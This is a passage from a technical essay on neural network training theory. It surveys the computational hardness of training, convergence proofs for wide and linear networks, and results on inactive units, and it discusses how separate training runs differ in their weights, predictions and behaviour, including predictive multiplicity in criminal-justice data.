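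Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) removed this limitation in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*. Their networks have two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLU units and two outputs, with every possible connection between neighbouring layers. The graph of each output looks like a folded sheet of paper, to which each hidden unit adds at most one crease. Bertschinger and colleagues place training points that fix the whole sheet except for the slope of one strip, which represents an unknown number $X$. Where strips overlap, a further training point can force their slopes to satisfy $X+Y=Z$. Because the two outputs share their creases, training points can also force $XY=1$. These two kinds of equation can encode any problem in the class, and the network can fit the data exactly if and only if the equations have a solution.

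Some of these datasets contain only whole numbers but require irrational weights for a perfect fit. A computer that stores each weight in 32 bits cannot represent those weights exactly, whatever training algorithm it uses. This matters less in practice, because developers rarely need the exact optimum. Abrahamsen and colleagues say they do not know whether getting close to the optimum is equally hard.

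The difficulty depends on details of the network. Bertschinger and colleagues explain that the problem for two-layer ReLU networks is in NP with one output instead of two, though it remains NP-hard. Even a single ReLU unit, which is a linear model with negative outputs set to zero, is NP-hard to train when the number of inputs isn't fixed. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), with some other activation functions there might be no algorithm that always decides the problem.

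Unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, these results rule out a theorem that GD quickly finds a global minimiser for every network and dataset. They do not rule out a theorem with no limit on running time, which Lipton's passage does not mention. The proofs only need some hard datasets to exist, so they do not show how hard training is on typical data. Bertschinger and colleagues compare training with the art gallery problem, which asks how few guards can watch a whole gallery. That problem is complete for the same complexity class as training, but specialised heuristics solve it well in practice.

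The hardness also disappears if the network is large enough. A two-layer ReLU network with more hidden units than training examples can fit the data exactly, provided no input appears with two different answers. Developers can therefore avoid the worst cases by adding units. However, *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that minimising the number of hidden units exactly is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, even with one input and one output.

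### Why great width helps gradient descent

The existence of a perfect fit does not show that GD will find it. For very wide networks, we can prove that it does by looking at how the gradient depends on the errors. Let $r_i=f_w(x_i)-y_i$ be the error on example $i$, and for convenience let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors:

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i^2$$

Its gradient is $\sum_i r_i\nabla f_w(x_i)$, so the squared length of the gradient is

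$$\|\nabla L(w)\|^2=\sum_{i,j}r_i\,r_j\,K_{ij}\qquad\text{with}\qquad K_{ij}=\nabla f_w(x_i)\cdot\nabla f_w(x_j)$$

The matrix $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Its entries measure how far a small change to the weights that alters the prediction on one example also alters the prediction on another. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$, then

$$\|\nabla L(w)\|^2\ge\lambda_{\min}\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i^2=2\lambda_{\min}L(w)$$

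So wherever $\lambda_{\min}$ is positive, the gradient is zero only if the loss is zero. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality that Dereich and Jentzen assumed, but here it follows from a property of the network.

When GD takes infinitely small steps, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared gradient norm. If $\lambda_{\min}$ stays above some positive number $\lambda$ throughout training, then

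$$\frac{dL}{dt}=-\|\nabla L\|^2\le-2\lambda L\qquad\text{and so}\qquad L(t)\le L(0)\,e^{-2\lambda t}$$

With steps of size $\eta$ that are small enough for the descent lemma, each step multiplies the loss by at most $1-\eta\lambda$.

The poor local minimum of the two-unit network violates the condition. At that minimum, both units are inactive at $x=-1$, so the gradient of the prediction at $x=-1$ is zero and $\lambda_{\min}=0$. At the perfect solution $w=a=(1,-1)$, the NTK has 2 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, so $\lambda_{\min}=2$.

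To see how width helps, give this network $m$ hidden units:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_jx)$$

If all the weights are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, $\lambda_{\min}$ starts at zero only if all the $w_j$ have the same sign, because one of the two training points then activates no unit. The probability of this is one half with two units and about 1 in 500,000 with twenty. With thousands of units, $\lambda_{\min}$ starts close to 1.

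It also has to stay positive during training. The inequality above limits the total distance that the weights travel to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2L(0)}{\lambda}}$$

In the example, this is typically about 1.7, however many units there are. With 10,000 units, the vector of all the weights has length about 141, so training changes it by little more than 1%. This barely changes the NTK. The weights would have to move much further for $\lambda_{\min}$ to get close to zero, and the loss vanishes before they move that far.

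Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018 and showed that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. For networks of finite width, Du, Póczos and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) that if a two-layer ReLU network is wide enough and no two training inputs are parallel, gradient descent from random starting weights brings the squared training error to zero exponentially fast, with high probability. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Yuanzhi Li and Zhao Song proved similar results for deep networks and for stochastic gradient descent, where the required width grows polynomially with the number of examples and the depth.

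Some form of the condition on parallel inputs is necessary. A ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output when its input doubles, so it cannot fit unrelated answers at $x$ and $2x$. The inputs 1 and −1 in the example do not have this problem because they point in opposite directions.

### The lazy regime

These proofs work because the network behaves almost like a linear model in fixed features. The features are the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, taken at the starting weights. These gradients hardly change during training, so the loss stays close to a convex function of the weights throughout. Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach called this lazy training and argued that it comes from the scale of the model's output and is not specific to neural networks.

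A forecaster with a single parameter can also train lazily. Suppose it predicts $\alpha(w^2-1)$ degrees for every day and starts at $w=1$, where its forecast is 0. If the average temperature is 4 and $\alpha=1$, GD has to move $w$ to about 2.24, which more than doubles the slope of the forecast with respect to $w$. If $\alpha=100$, GD moves $w$ only to about 1.02, and the slope changes by 2%. The larger scale also lets the forecaster match the average in the colder town, which is −4. With $\alpha=1$ the forecast cannot go below −1, but with $\alpha=100$ it reaches −4 at about $w=0.98$.

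Chizat and colleagues objected that lazy training leaves out feature learning, in which the hidden units change what they respond to. A lazily trained image classifier must rely on the more or less random features it started with. In their experiments, standard image-recognition networks performed worse when trained lazily, so they thought lazy training was unlikely to explain the success of deep learning. The convergence proofs are still correct, but they may describe a kind of training that developers have good reason to avoid.

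One reply is to divide the sum over hidden units by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$, as Bach and Chizat (2021) do in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*. The units then have to move substantially to change the output, so their features can change. The output is now an average over the units, so it depends only on their distribution. Mixing two distributions mixes the outputs in the same proportions, so the loss is a convex function of the distribution. This avoids the problem of swapped units, because swapping two units leaves the distribution unchanged.

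Convexity doesn't guarantee that GD reaches a global minimum, because GD moves each unit a little at a time and cannot replace one distribution of units with a mixture of two. It still gets stuck if all the units start at zero. Bach and Chizat state that training an infinitely wide network leads to a global minimum if the initial units cover all directions and training converges. Roughly, if the loss is not yet minimal, growing the units in some direction would reduce it, and the network already has units pointing that way.

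This result covers feature learning but guarantees less than Du's theorem. Bach and Chizat cannot show that training always converges or say how long it takes. In the available estimates, the width a finite network needs to follow the infinite one grows exponentially with training time. The result also covers only one hidden layer, and for ReLU it requires stronger assumptions about the data and the initialization.

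### Convergence with noise

The eigenvalue argument requires only that $\lambda_{\min}$ stay positive, so the weights need not stay near their starting values. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) use random noise to prove that it stays positive even if the weights move far from those values.

They study continuous-time Langevin dynamics, in which the weights follow the gradient while random noise pushes them in every direction:

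$$dw=-\nabla L(w)\,dt-\frac{1}{\beta}\Lambda w\,dt+\sqrt{\frac{2}{\beta}}\,dB$$

Here $B$ is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and a larger $\beta$ means less noise. The term with $\Lambda$ pulls the weights towards zero, as a ridge penalty does. Tsipory and colleagues choose $\Lambda$ so that, without the loss, the pull would balance the noise and the weights would keep their starting distribution.

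With the loss included, the distribution changes, but a version of the second law of thermodynamics limits how much. An event that is extremely unlikely at the start cannot become common during training. If $P_t(A)$ is the probability of an event $A$ at time $t$, their inequality implies roughly

$$P_t(A)\lesssim P_0(A)^{c/\beta}$$

for some constant $c$. The event to avoid is that $\lambda_{\min}$ falls below a safe level. With $m$ units in each hidden layer and $n$ examples, its probability at the start is at most about $e^{-m/n}$, if we ignore constants and logarithms. During training it is then at most about $e^{-m/(\beta n)}$, so the width must be well above $\beta n$.

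Too much noise also keeps the loss high. Tsipory and colleagues prove that the expected loss falls exponentially to a floor above zero. With the standard scaling of the weights, the floor is of order $n/\beta$ for one hidden layer and $n^2/\beta$ for more. A low floor thus requires $\beta$ to be larger than $n$ or $n^2$, respectively. Since the width $m$ must exceed $\beta n$, the required width is of order $n^2$ for one hidden layer and $n^3$ for deeper networks.

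Tsipory and colleagues don't apply these conditions to a particular dataset, but we can estimate the widths for 50,000 examples if we again ignore constants and logarithms. Then $n^2$ is 2.5 billion units per layer and $n^3$ is 125 trillion. Two neighbouring hidden layers of 125 trillion units would have about $1.6\times10^{28}$ weights between them. These widths correspond to a floor just below 1, which is a weak target because, with answers of 1 and −1, a network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0.5 on their scale. A floor of 0.01 would require about a hundred times as many units.

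For comparison, Tsipory and colleagues cite proofs for training without noise that need widths of order $n^{5/3}$ for one hidden layer and $n^2$ for deeper networks. For 50,000 examples, these are about 68 million and 2.5 billion. Allowing training to move far from its starting point therefore increases the required width, although more than 50,000 units would be enough for a perfect fit to exist. They think their width for deep networks could perhaps be reduced, but that the extra width for one hidden layer is intrinsic to their method.

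The theorem covers deep networks with one output and smooth activation functions such as tanh, but not ReLU. The inputs must be sufficiently distinct, while the answers only have to be bounded. Because the noise never stops, the weights never settle at one point. For networks with one hidden layer, Tsipory and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, switching off the noise after a suitable time makes the loss go to zero with high probability.

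They trained a network with one hidden layer at several noise levels and once without noise. With noise, the gradients of the network's outputs turned far from their starting directions, which indicates that the network had left the lazy regime, although the theorem does not rule out lazy training. The loss levelled off at values proportional to $1/\beta$, as the theory predicts. These experiments support the theory, but Langevin noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point, whereas SGD's noise can vanish when the network fits every example.

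### Inactive units and missed minima

In *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that as ReLU networks grow, the probability that training ever reaches or approaches the lowest achievable loss tends to zero. Their theorem covers SGD, Adam, AMSGrad and several other optimisers, with any sequence of step sizes.

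The cause is inactive units. Suppose a hidden unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$ for an input $x$ between 0 and 1. If $b$ and $w+b$ are both negative, the unit outputs zero for every such input. The gradient with respect to $w$ and $b$ is then zero, as in the flat region of the two-unit network's loss, so GD, SGD and Adam never change them and the unit stays inactive.

If $w$ and $b$ start as independent standard normal numbers, a unit is inactive with probability $3/8$. A layer of 20 such units has at least three inactive ones with probability about 99.3%. Do and colleagues prove that if a network cannot fit the data exactly, having at least three inactive units in the first hidden layer makes its lowest reachable loss strictly higher. The network is effectively smaller than the developer intended, and it lacks units that would have helped lower the loss.

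Depth can have the same effect. Suppose a network has two units in each hidden layer, and all the weights and biases entering one of the later layers are negative. That layer receives only positive numbers or zeros, so both its units output zero and the network gives the same output for every input. If each weight and bias is equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of this happening in a given layer is at least 1 in 64. With 200 such layers, the probability that it happens in at least one of them is about 96%.

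The theorem does not establish how much higher the loss is. A network with 1,000 hidden units, of which 375 are inactive, can still do as well as the best network with 625, whose loss may be only slightly higher than that of the best network with 1,000. Do and colleagues emphasise that SGD may well train networks successfully by reaching a loss close to the lowest possible. Their result shows only that, in the setting they study, convergence to a global minimiser cannot explain this success.

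The chance that a unit is inactive for every possible input also depends on the number of inputs. For a colour image described by 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, a first-layer unit with standard normal weights and bias has less than one chance in $10^{800}$ of being inactive for every possible image. A network would need roughly $10^{800}$ first-layer units or more before such a unit became likely. A unit is more likely to be inactive on all the training images, but the theorem's proof doesn't rely on that.

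The theorem is consistent with the wide-network results because it assumes that the lowest reachable loss stays above zero as the networks grow. A wide enough network can fit any fixed set of distinct inputs exactly, so this assumption requires the number of examples to grow with the width. The theorems of Du and others consider the opposite case, in which the network has many more units than it needs. Some units may be inactive there too, but the rest can still fit every example. In the example with the training points 1 and −1, one active unit for each point is enough.

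Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025), in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, extend the argument from the training loss to the expected error over the data distribution. They prove that training has a positive probability of missing the lowest reachable error for every fully connected network with at least one hidden layer and an activation function that is flat over some interval, unless the best prediction is the same for every input. This probability could be very small for a fixed network, but it approaches one as depth increases if the activation function is flat for all sufficiently negative inputs, as ReLU is.

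### Deep linear networks

A more favourable result holds for deep linear networks, which need not be very wide. In *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018) rescale the inputs to be uncorrelated and equal in strength, and prove that GD then reduces the squared error exponentially to its global minimum under three conditions. Every hidden layer must be at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. The starting weights of neighbouring layers must be roughly balanced in size. The starting loss must be lower than that of any solution in which the product of the weight matrices loses rank.

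With two layers of one weight each and the loss $\frac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$, the condition on the starting loss requires $w_1w_2$ to be positive. With small steps, gradient descent converges to $(1,1)$ from $(0.1,0.1)$, but to the saddle point at zero from $(0.1,-0.1)$. The balance condition prevents one weight from being so large that an ordinary step overshoots.

For networks with one output, small random starting weights satisfy the condition on the loss about half the time. Arora and colleagues give a random scheme for choosing starting weights that satisfies all the conditions with constant probability, so a developer whose first attempt fails can try again. The guaranteed speed is low. For three layers with one weight each, a target of 1 and weights whose product starts at 0.5, their theorem allows a step size of about $6\times10^{-7}$. At that step size, reducing the loss to a millionth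 of its starting value could take about 58 million steps.

### Convex versions of two-layer networks

Another approach replaces the network's training problem with a convex one. Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen showed in 2020 how to do this for two-layer ReLU networks with one output and a ridge penalty. On a given dataset, each hidden unit is active on some subset of the examples, and only finitely many subsets are possible. On its subset, a unit contributes

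$$a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)=(aw)\cdot x$$

which is linear in the vector $v=aw$. On the other examples it contributes zero. If we introduce vectors $v$ for every possible subset, the predictions become linear in these vectors and the squared error becomes convex. Linear inequalities ensure that each unit is active on the right examples. The penalty $\frac12(a^2+\|w\|^2)$ becomes $\|v\|$, because the cheapest way to produce a given $v$ is to make $a$ and $w$ equally long.

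If the network has enough hidden units (at most $n+1$ are needed), a solution of the convex problem gives a global minimiser for the network. An ordinary convex solver can find it, so a developer is guaranteed a global minimum for a model that can learn its features. The drawback is that the number of subsets grows rapidly with the number of features. With 50,000 examples, there are at most 100,000 subsets for two features, but about $10^{37}$ for ten. The theorem also does not show that GD on the original weights would reach the same loss.

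### Which claims the theorems prove

The table compares these theorems on the five claims in Lipton's contrast. None of the theorems proves that the weights are unique or that the network performs well on new data.

| Theorem | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Claims proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Very wide two-layer ReLU network; no parallel inputs; GD from a random start | Training loss falls exponentially to zero with high probability | Convergence and global minimiser; known in advance if developers can bound the NTK's smallest eigenvalue for future inputs |
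| Bach and Chizat | Infinitely wide two-layer network; starting units in all directions; training converges | The limit is a global minimum | Global minimiser only, since convergence is an assumption |
| Tsipory and colleagues | Smooth activation; distinct inputs; constant noise; width of order $n^2$ or $n^3$ | Expected loss falls exponentially to a low floor | Nearly minimal loss, known in advance for suitable inputs; the weights do not converge |
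| Arora and colleagues | Deep linear network; rescaled inputs; suitable starting weights | Loss falls exponentially to its minimum | Convergence and global minimiser, if the start meets the conditions |
| Pilanci and Ergen | Two-layer ReLU network with a ridge penalty and enough units; convex solver | The solution is a global minimiser for the network | Convergence and global minimiser, known in advance, but not for GD |
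| Do and colleagues | Growing ReLU networks; random start; data that they cannot fit exactly | Training misses the lowest reachable loss with probability tending to one | None; disproves the global-minimiser claim in this setting |

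## Whether training twice gives the same model

Two training runs of the same network on the same data rarely end at the same weights. This may be harmless, because networks with different weights can make identical predictions. In experiments, the two networks usually get almost the same score on a standard test, but their predictions differ on many individual examples, and they can behave very differently on examples unlike the training data.

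### Three senses of a unique solution

If training has "a unique solution", two runs on the same data might end with:

- the same parameters;
- the same input–output function, so that the two models agree on every possible input;
- the same behaviour on the inputs that matter, meaning those the model will meet in use.

Models with the same parameters compute the same function, so they behave alike on every input. But models with different parameters can also compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the function. A layer of 512 different units has about $10^{1166}$ possible orderings, all of which give the same predictions, so someone who only uses the predictions has no reason to care which ordering training found.

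The two greenhouse models with duplicated thermometers compute different functions, but they behave alike on every input that matters if the thermometers always agree in use. Whether two models are the same in the third sense therefore depends on where people will use them as well as on how they were trained.

### What differs from run to run

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the sources of randomness in training. The initial weights and the order of the examples are random. Developers often also flip or crop images at random, or switch off random units at each step. A program generates most of these choices from a starting number called the seed, so reusing the seed repeats them.

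Two training runs with the same seed can still differ, because computers round after each addition and the result can depend on the order of a sum. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that different GPU designs may split the same sum differently. Results can vary even on one GPU. Summers and Dinneen note that cuDNN, a widely used library of network operations, typically doesn't repeat its calculations exactly, because doing so makes it about 15% slower.

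### Why a strongly convex loss removes the differences

Suppose two GD runs on the same smooth, strongly convex loss have reached $u_t$ and $v_t$, and both use a step size $\eta$ of at most $1/\beta$. The loss has curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction, so each step brings the runs closer together:

$$\|u_{t+1}-v_{t+1}\|\le(1-\eta\mu)\,\|u_t-v_t\|$$

The effect of the initial weights therefore dies out exponentially. Now suppose that rounding moves each run by up to $\varepsilon$ at every step. Rounding can then push the runs apart by at most $2\varepsilon$ per step, while the loss keeps pulling them together. Their eventual distance is at most

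$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\eta\mu}$$

For ridge regression with inputs of length at most 1, $\lambda=0.01$ and a step size of $1/2.02$, the two runs end within about $200\varepsilon$ of each other, where $\varepsilon$ is the most that rounding can move the weights in one step. If $\varepsilon$ is a ten-millionth, that is about 0.00002.

Full-batch GD uses every example at each step, so the order of the examples affects the result only through rounding. SGD runs that see the examples in different orders converge to the same weights if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. If the step size is constant, their weights continue to differ by roughly the noise floor.

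Summers and Dinneen observed this stability in linear classifiers. When they changed one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, the weights stayed close to those of the original run throughout training. They attribute this to convexity, which is enough to explain it, because the inequality with $\mu=0$ implies that a GD step never moves two runs further apart.

### How networks amplify small differences

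Networks respond very differently. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, varying one source of randomness at a time. They trained 100 networks for each row of this table.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy | Images on which two networks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Order of examples | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Random changes to images | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
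| cuDNN arithmetic | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 points | 10.7% |

The networks were about 90% accurate. Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so two such networks could disagree on at most about 20% of the images. They disagreed on more than half of that maximum, even when the only difference between them was rounding.

Summers and Dinneen then changed a single initial weight in its last binary digit, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, one network was 41% accurate and the other 31%. Both ended at about 90%. When they repeated this with other weights, the final networks varied roughly as much as in the table. The rows of the table look alike because training amplifies any difference, however small, and the source of the difference hardly affects how much the final networks vary.

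In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network for a while, copied it, nudged the copy's weights, and finished training both with identical randomness. Nudging one weight early in training reliably sent the copy to a different low region of the loss surface, but the same nudge later did not. Wider and shallower networks were more stable, though still unstable near the start. Pretrained networks, which have already learned from other data, were far more stable than new ones, but more pretraining made some language models less stable.

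Summers and Dinneen had found that the start of training was not especially sensitive to randomness. Randomness that began only after 50 of 500 passes through the data still produced nearly the full spread in accuracy. The two results may be compatible, because networks can lie in the same region of low error and still give different answers.

A spread in test accuracy can also exaggerate the differences between models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 runs of training Google's 2018 language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of expected accuracy on new data was only 0.21 points. Most of the spread came from the particular examples in the test set. For a larger version of BERT, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so some of its runs really were better than others.

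### Equal scores and unequal behaviour

The best-known early evidence on the third sense of sameness dates from around 2020. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, meaning that they trained each copy further on a specific task, in this case deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small final classifier varied between copies.

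On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. McCoy and colleagues then used a harder test, designed to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On questions of this type, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, although guessing would give 50%. The spread was much smaller when the first sentence was in the passive voice, where no model got more than 4% right.

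D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, named the general problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. They illustrate this with a model of an epidemic, in which $\beta$ is now the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ is how long an infection lasts. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate

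$$\beta-\frac{1}{D}$$

Early data therefore determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.3 per day both when $\beta=0.5$ per day and $D=5$ days and when $\beta=0.4$ and $D=10$. But the first epidemic peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 40%. The forecast the developer gets depends on where gradient descent starts.

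D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, pairs of networks disagreed on 51% of the pictures, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. This higher disagreement is less striking given that the networks got only 26% of the ObjectNet pictures right, so they could often disagree by making different mistakes. Their accuracies on ObjectNet had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points.

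The medical results were also mixed. Ten models for detecting eye disease varied more in quality on images from a type of camera absent from their training data, and the smaller number of those images was unlikely to explain this. Ten models for classifying skin conditions varied more on some skin types than on others, but small samples could account for most of that difference.

### Language models trained from several seeds

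In McCoy's experiment, every model began with the same pretrained weights. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared language models that differed from the start of pretraining. It covered five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each size using different initial weights and batches. Accuracy was generally consistent across runs, but in two of the ten runs at the largest size, the training loss jumped suddenly and the final scores were worse.

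The models agreed much less about individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ended at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular answers, two models with this kappa would choose the same answer 62.5% of the time.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used these models to compare the probabilities they assign to the next token, a word or piece of a word. They measured the difference between two models' probabilities $p$ and $q$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

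$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

This is zero only if the probabilities are identical. The models start similar because they treat every token as about equally likely. They become more alike as they learn how common each token is, then diverge sharply as they begin to use the context. After about 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps, the larger models slowly become more alike again. The smallest models end up about as different as they started, and on rare tokens models can end up more different than they started. The loss falls throughout, so two models can become less alike while each gets better at predicting text.

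Larger models may vary less between training runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters, trained from three seeds, averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% on a set of tasks. But models with close averages can still disagree on many individual answers, as the PolyPythias models did.

Other recent studies found that the seed mattered a great deal. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models to add and tested them on longer problems than those in training. At many model sizes, the scores fell into a high group and a low group, so the seed could decide whether a model seemed to have learned addition. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the fine-tuning seed produced about twice as much variance as the limited size of the test did. The researchers concluded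 that they had been reporting differences between training methods that were too small to distinguish from chance.

### Low-loss paths and similar representations

Other evidence suggests that separately trained networks have more in common than their weights and answers imply. Researchers often compare two solutions by walking in a straight line from one to the other and checking whether the loss rises. The loss barrier between $u$ and $v$ is

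$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big((1-\alpha)u+\alpha v\big)-(1-\alpha)L(u)-\alpha L(v)\Big]$$

A convex loss has no barriers, by the definition of convexity. The barrier between the two swapped solutions of the two-unit network is 1, but it disappears if we first relabel the units of one solution to match the other.

For larger networks, researchers look for the relabelling that makes two networks' hidden units most alike. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes a 2022 conjecture that, after this relabelling, two SGD solutions are likely to be connected by a straight line along which loss stays low. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports loss barriers close to zero between aligned image classifiers on CIFAR-10, though results were better for wide networks and worse for deep ones. It also cites evidence that a curved path of low error can join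 nearly any two solutions without relabelling.

Transformers have further symmetries, such as rotations of their internal coordinates that leave the predictions unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) accounts for these and finds straight paths with low or zero barriers between separately trained GPT-2 models.

These results support a weaker version of the first sense of sameness. Up to relabelling and similar changes, separate runs often reach the same valley, but not the same point in it. The results provide little evidence of sameness in the second sense, because models along one valley floor can compute different functions. For example, a straight line of zero loss joins the greenhouse models that predict 10 and 30 degrees when one thermometer sits in ice. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* also describes a finding that very wide networks often have low-loss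 lines between them without any alignment, because averaging their weights works much like averaging the outputs of separate models.

In at least one case, however, models in different valleys also behave differently. McCoy and colleagues had suggested that their models varied because the loss surface has many equally attractive local minima. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later study of the same 100 models, which found that those relying on shared words and those using grammar lay in separate valleys.

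Networks can also resemble one another internally. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and other information from the hidden layers of their PolyPythias models, and the classifiers worked about equally well across seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale organisation in four runs of a small language model. These results are evidence that separate runs learn to process text in similar ways, but they don't show that the runs compute the same function. The PolyPythias models gave many different answers despite having similar representations.

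### Conflicting predictions from near-optimal linear models

A unique optimum avoids variation between runs, but it doesn't determine which model a developer should use. D'Amour gives the example of 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants are nearly duplicates, so each model used a different choice of variants to represent the groups of near-duplicates. The models did about equally well on British test subjects, but their results varied much more on a non-British group, and how well a model did on the first group barely predicted how well it did on the second. The researchers had chosen the variants before training, so the results would still have varied even if each model provably had a unique optimum.

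Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured how much the choice among good linear classifiers matters to individuals. Predictive multiplicity means that models with nearly equal accuracy give some people conflicting predictions. Let $h_0$ be the classifier with the fewest training errors, and let $S_\epsilon$ be the set of linear classifiers whose error rate is at most $\epsilon$ higher. Ambiguity is the proportion of people whose prediction at least one classifier in this set would change:

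$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in S_\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Discrepancy is the largest proportion of predictions that would change if the developer switched to a single other classifier:

$$\max_{h\in S_\epsilon}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)\big]$$

In a toy example, 100 people have two yes-or-no features, with 25 people for each combination. The right answer is "yes" for people with exactly one of the features. No linear classifier can get all four groups right, but there are four that each misclassify a different group and get the other three right. All four are 75% accurate, any two disagree about 50 people, and every person's prediction depends on which classifier the developer picks.

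Marx and colleagues then examined eight datasets on whether people accused or convicted of crimes were later rearrested or failed to appear in court. In one, based on data about the COMPAS risk-scoring tool, the best linear classifier misclassified 32.7% of the training examples. Among classifiers with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In a dataset on violent crime, 72.9% of African-Americans could receive a conflicting prediction, compared with 37.2% of Caucasians.

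A classifier can disagree with the best one without being measurably less accurate. In the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found a classifier that gave one person the opposite prediction from the best classifier, though the two had the same training and test error to a tenth of a point.

Marx and colleagues produced these figures by minimising the number of errors, which is not a convex loss, and searching for every competing classifier, so the figures don't describe what happens when someone trains the same linear model twice. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty would return the same model each time. They therefore also fitted 1,100 logistic regressions that differed only in the kind and strength of their penalties. Among the competing models in this collection, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy was 7%. A defendant's prediction can depend on the penalty setting even if training with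 a given setting always produces the same model.

A developer might try to break the tie with a second criterion. Marx and colleagues tried this on the COMPAS data by looking for the model with the smallest gap in accuracy between African-Americans and other groups, and found 102 competing models within 1% of the best.

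## What convergence implies for new data of the same kind

Training can converge to a single solution that predicts badly. A model's error on new data from the same source depends on how good the model class is, how many training examples there are, and how close training came to the minimum. In general, a proof of convergence covers only the last of these.

### Three parts of the error

Let $R(w)$ be the expected error of a model with parameters $w$ on a new example from the same source as the training data. Let $w^*$ be the setting with the lowest $R$, $\hat w$ the minimiser of the training loss, and $w_T$ the setting at which training stops. Then

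$$R(w_T)=\underbrace{R(w^*)}_{\text{model class}}+\underbrace{R(\hat w)-R(w^*)}_{\text{finite sample}}+\underbrace{R(w_T)-R(\hat w)}_{\text{incomplete optimisation}}$$

Suppose noon temperatures in the forecaster's town average 6 degrees over the year and typically differ from that by 8 degrees. The expected squared error of a constant forecast $w$ is then $64+(w-6)^2$. The three training days of −6, 4 and 14 degrees give $\hat w=4$. If GD starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1 and stops after two steps, at 1.44, the expected squared error is about 84.8:

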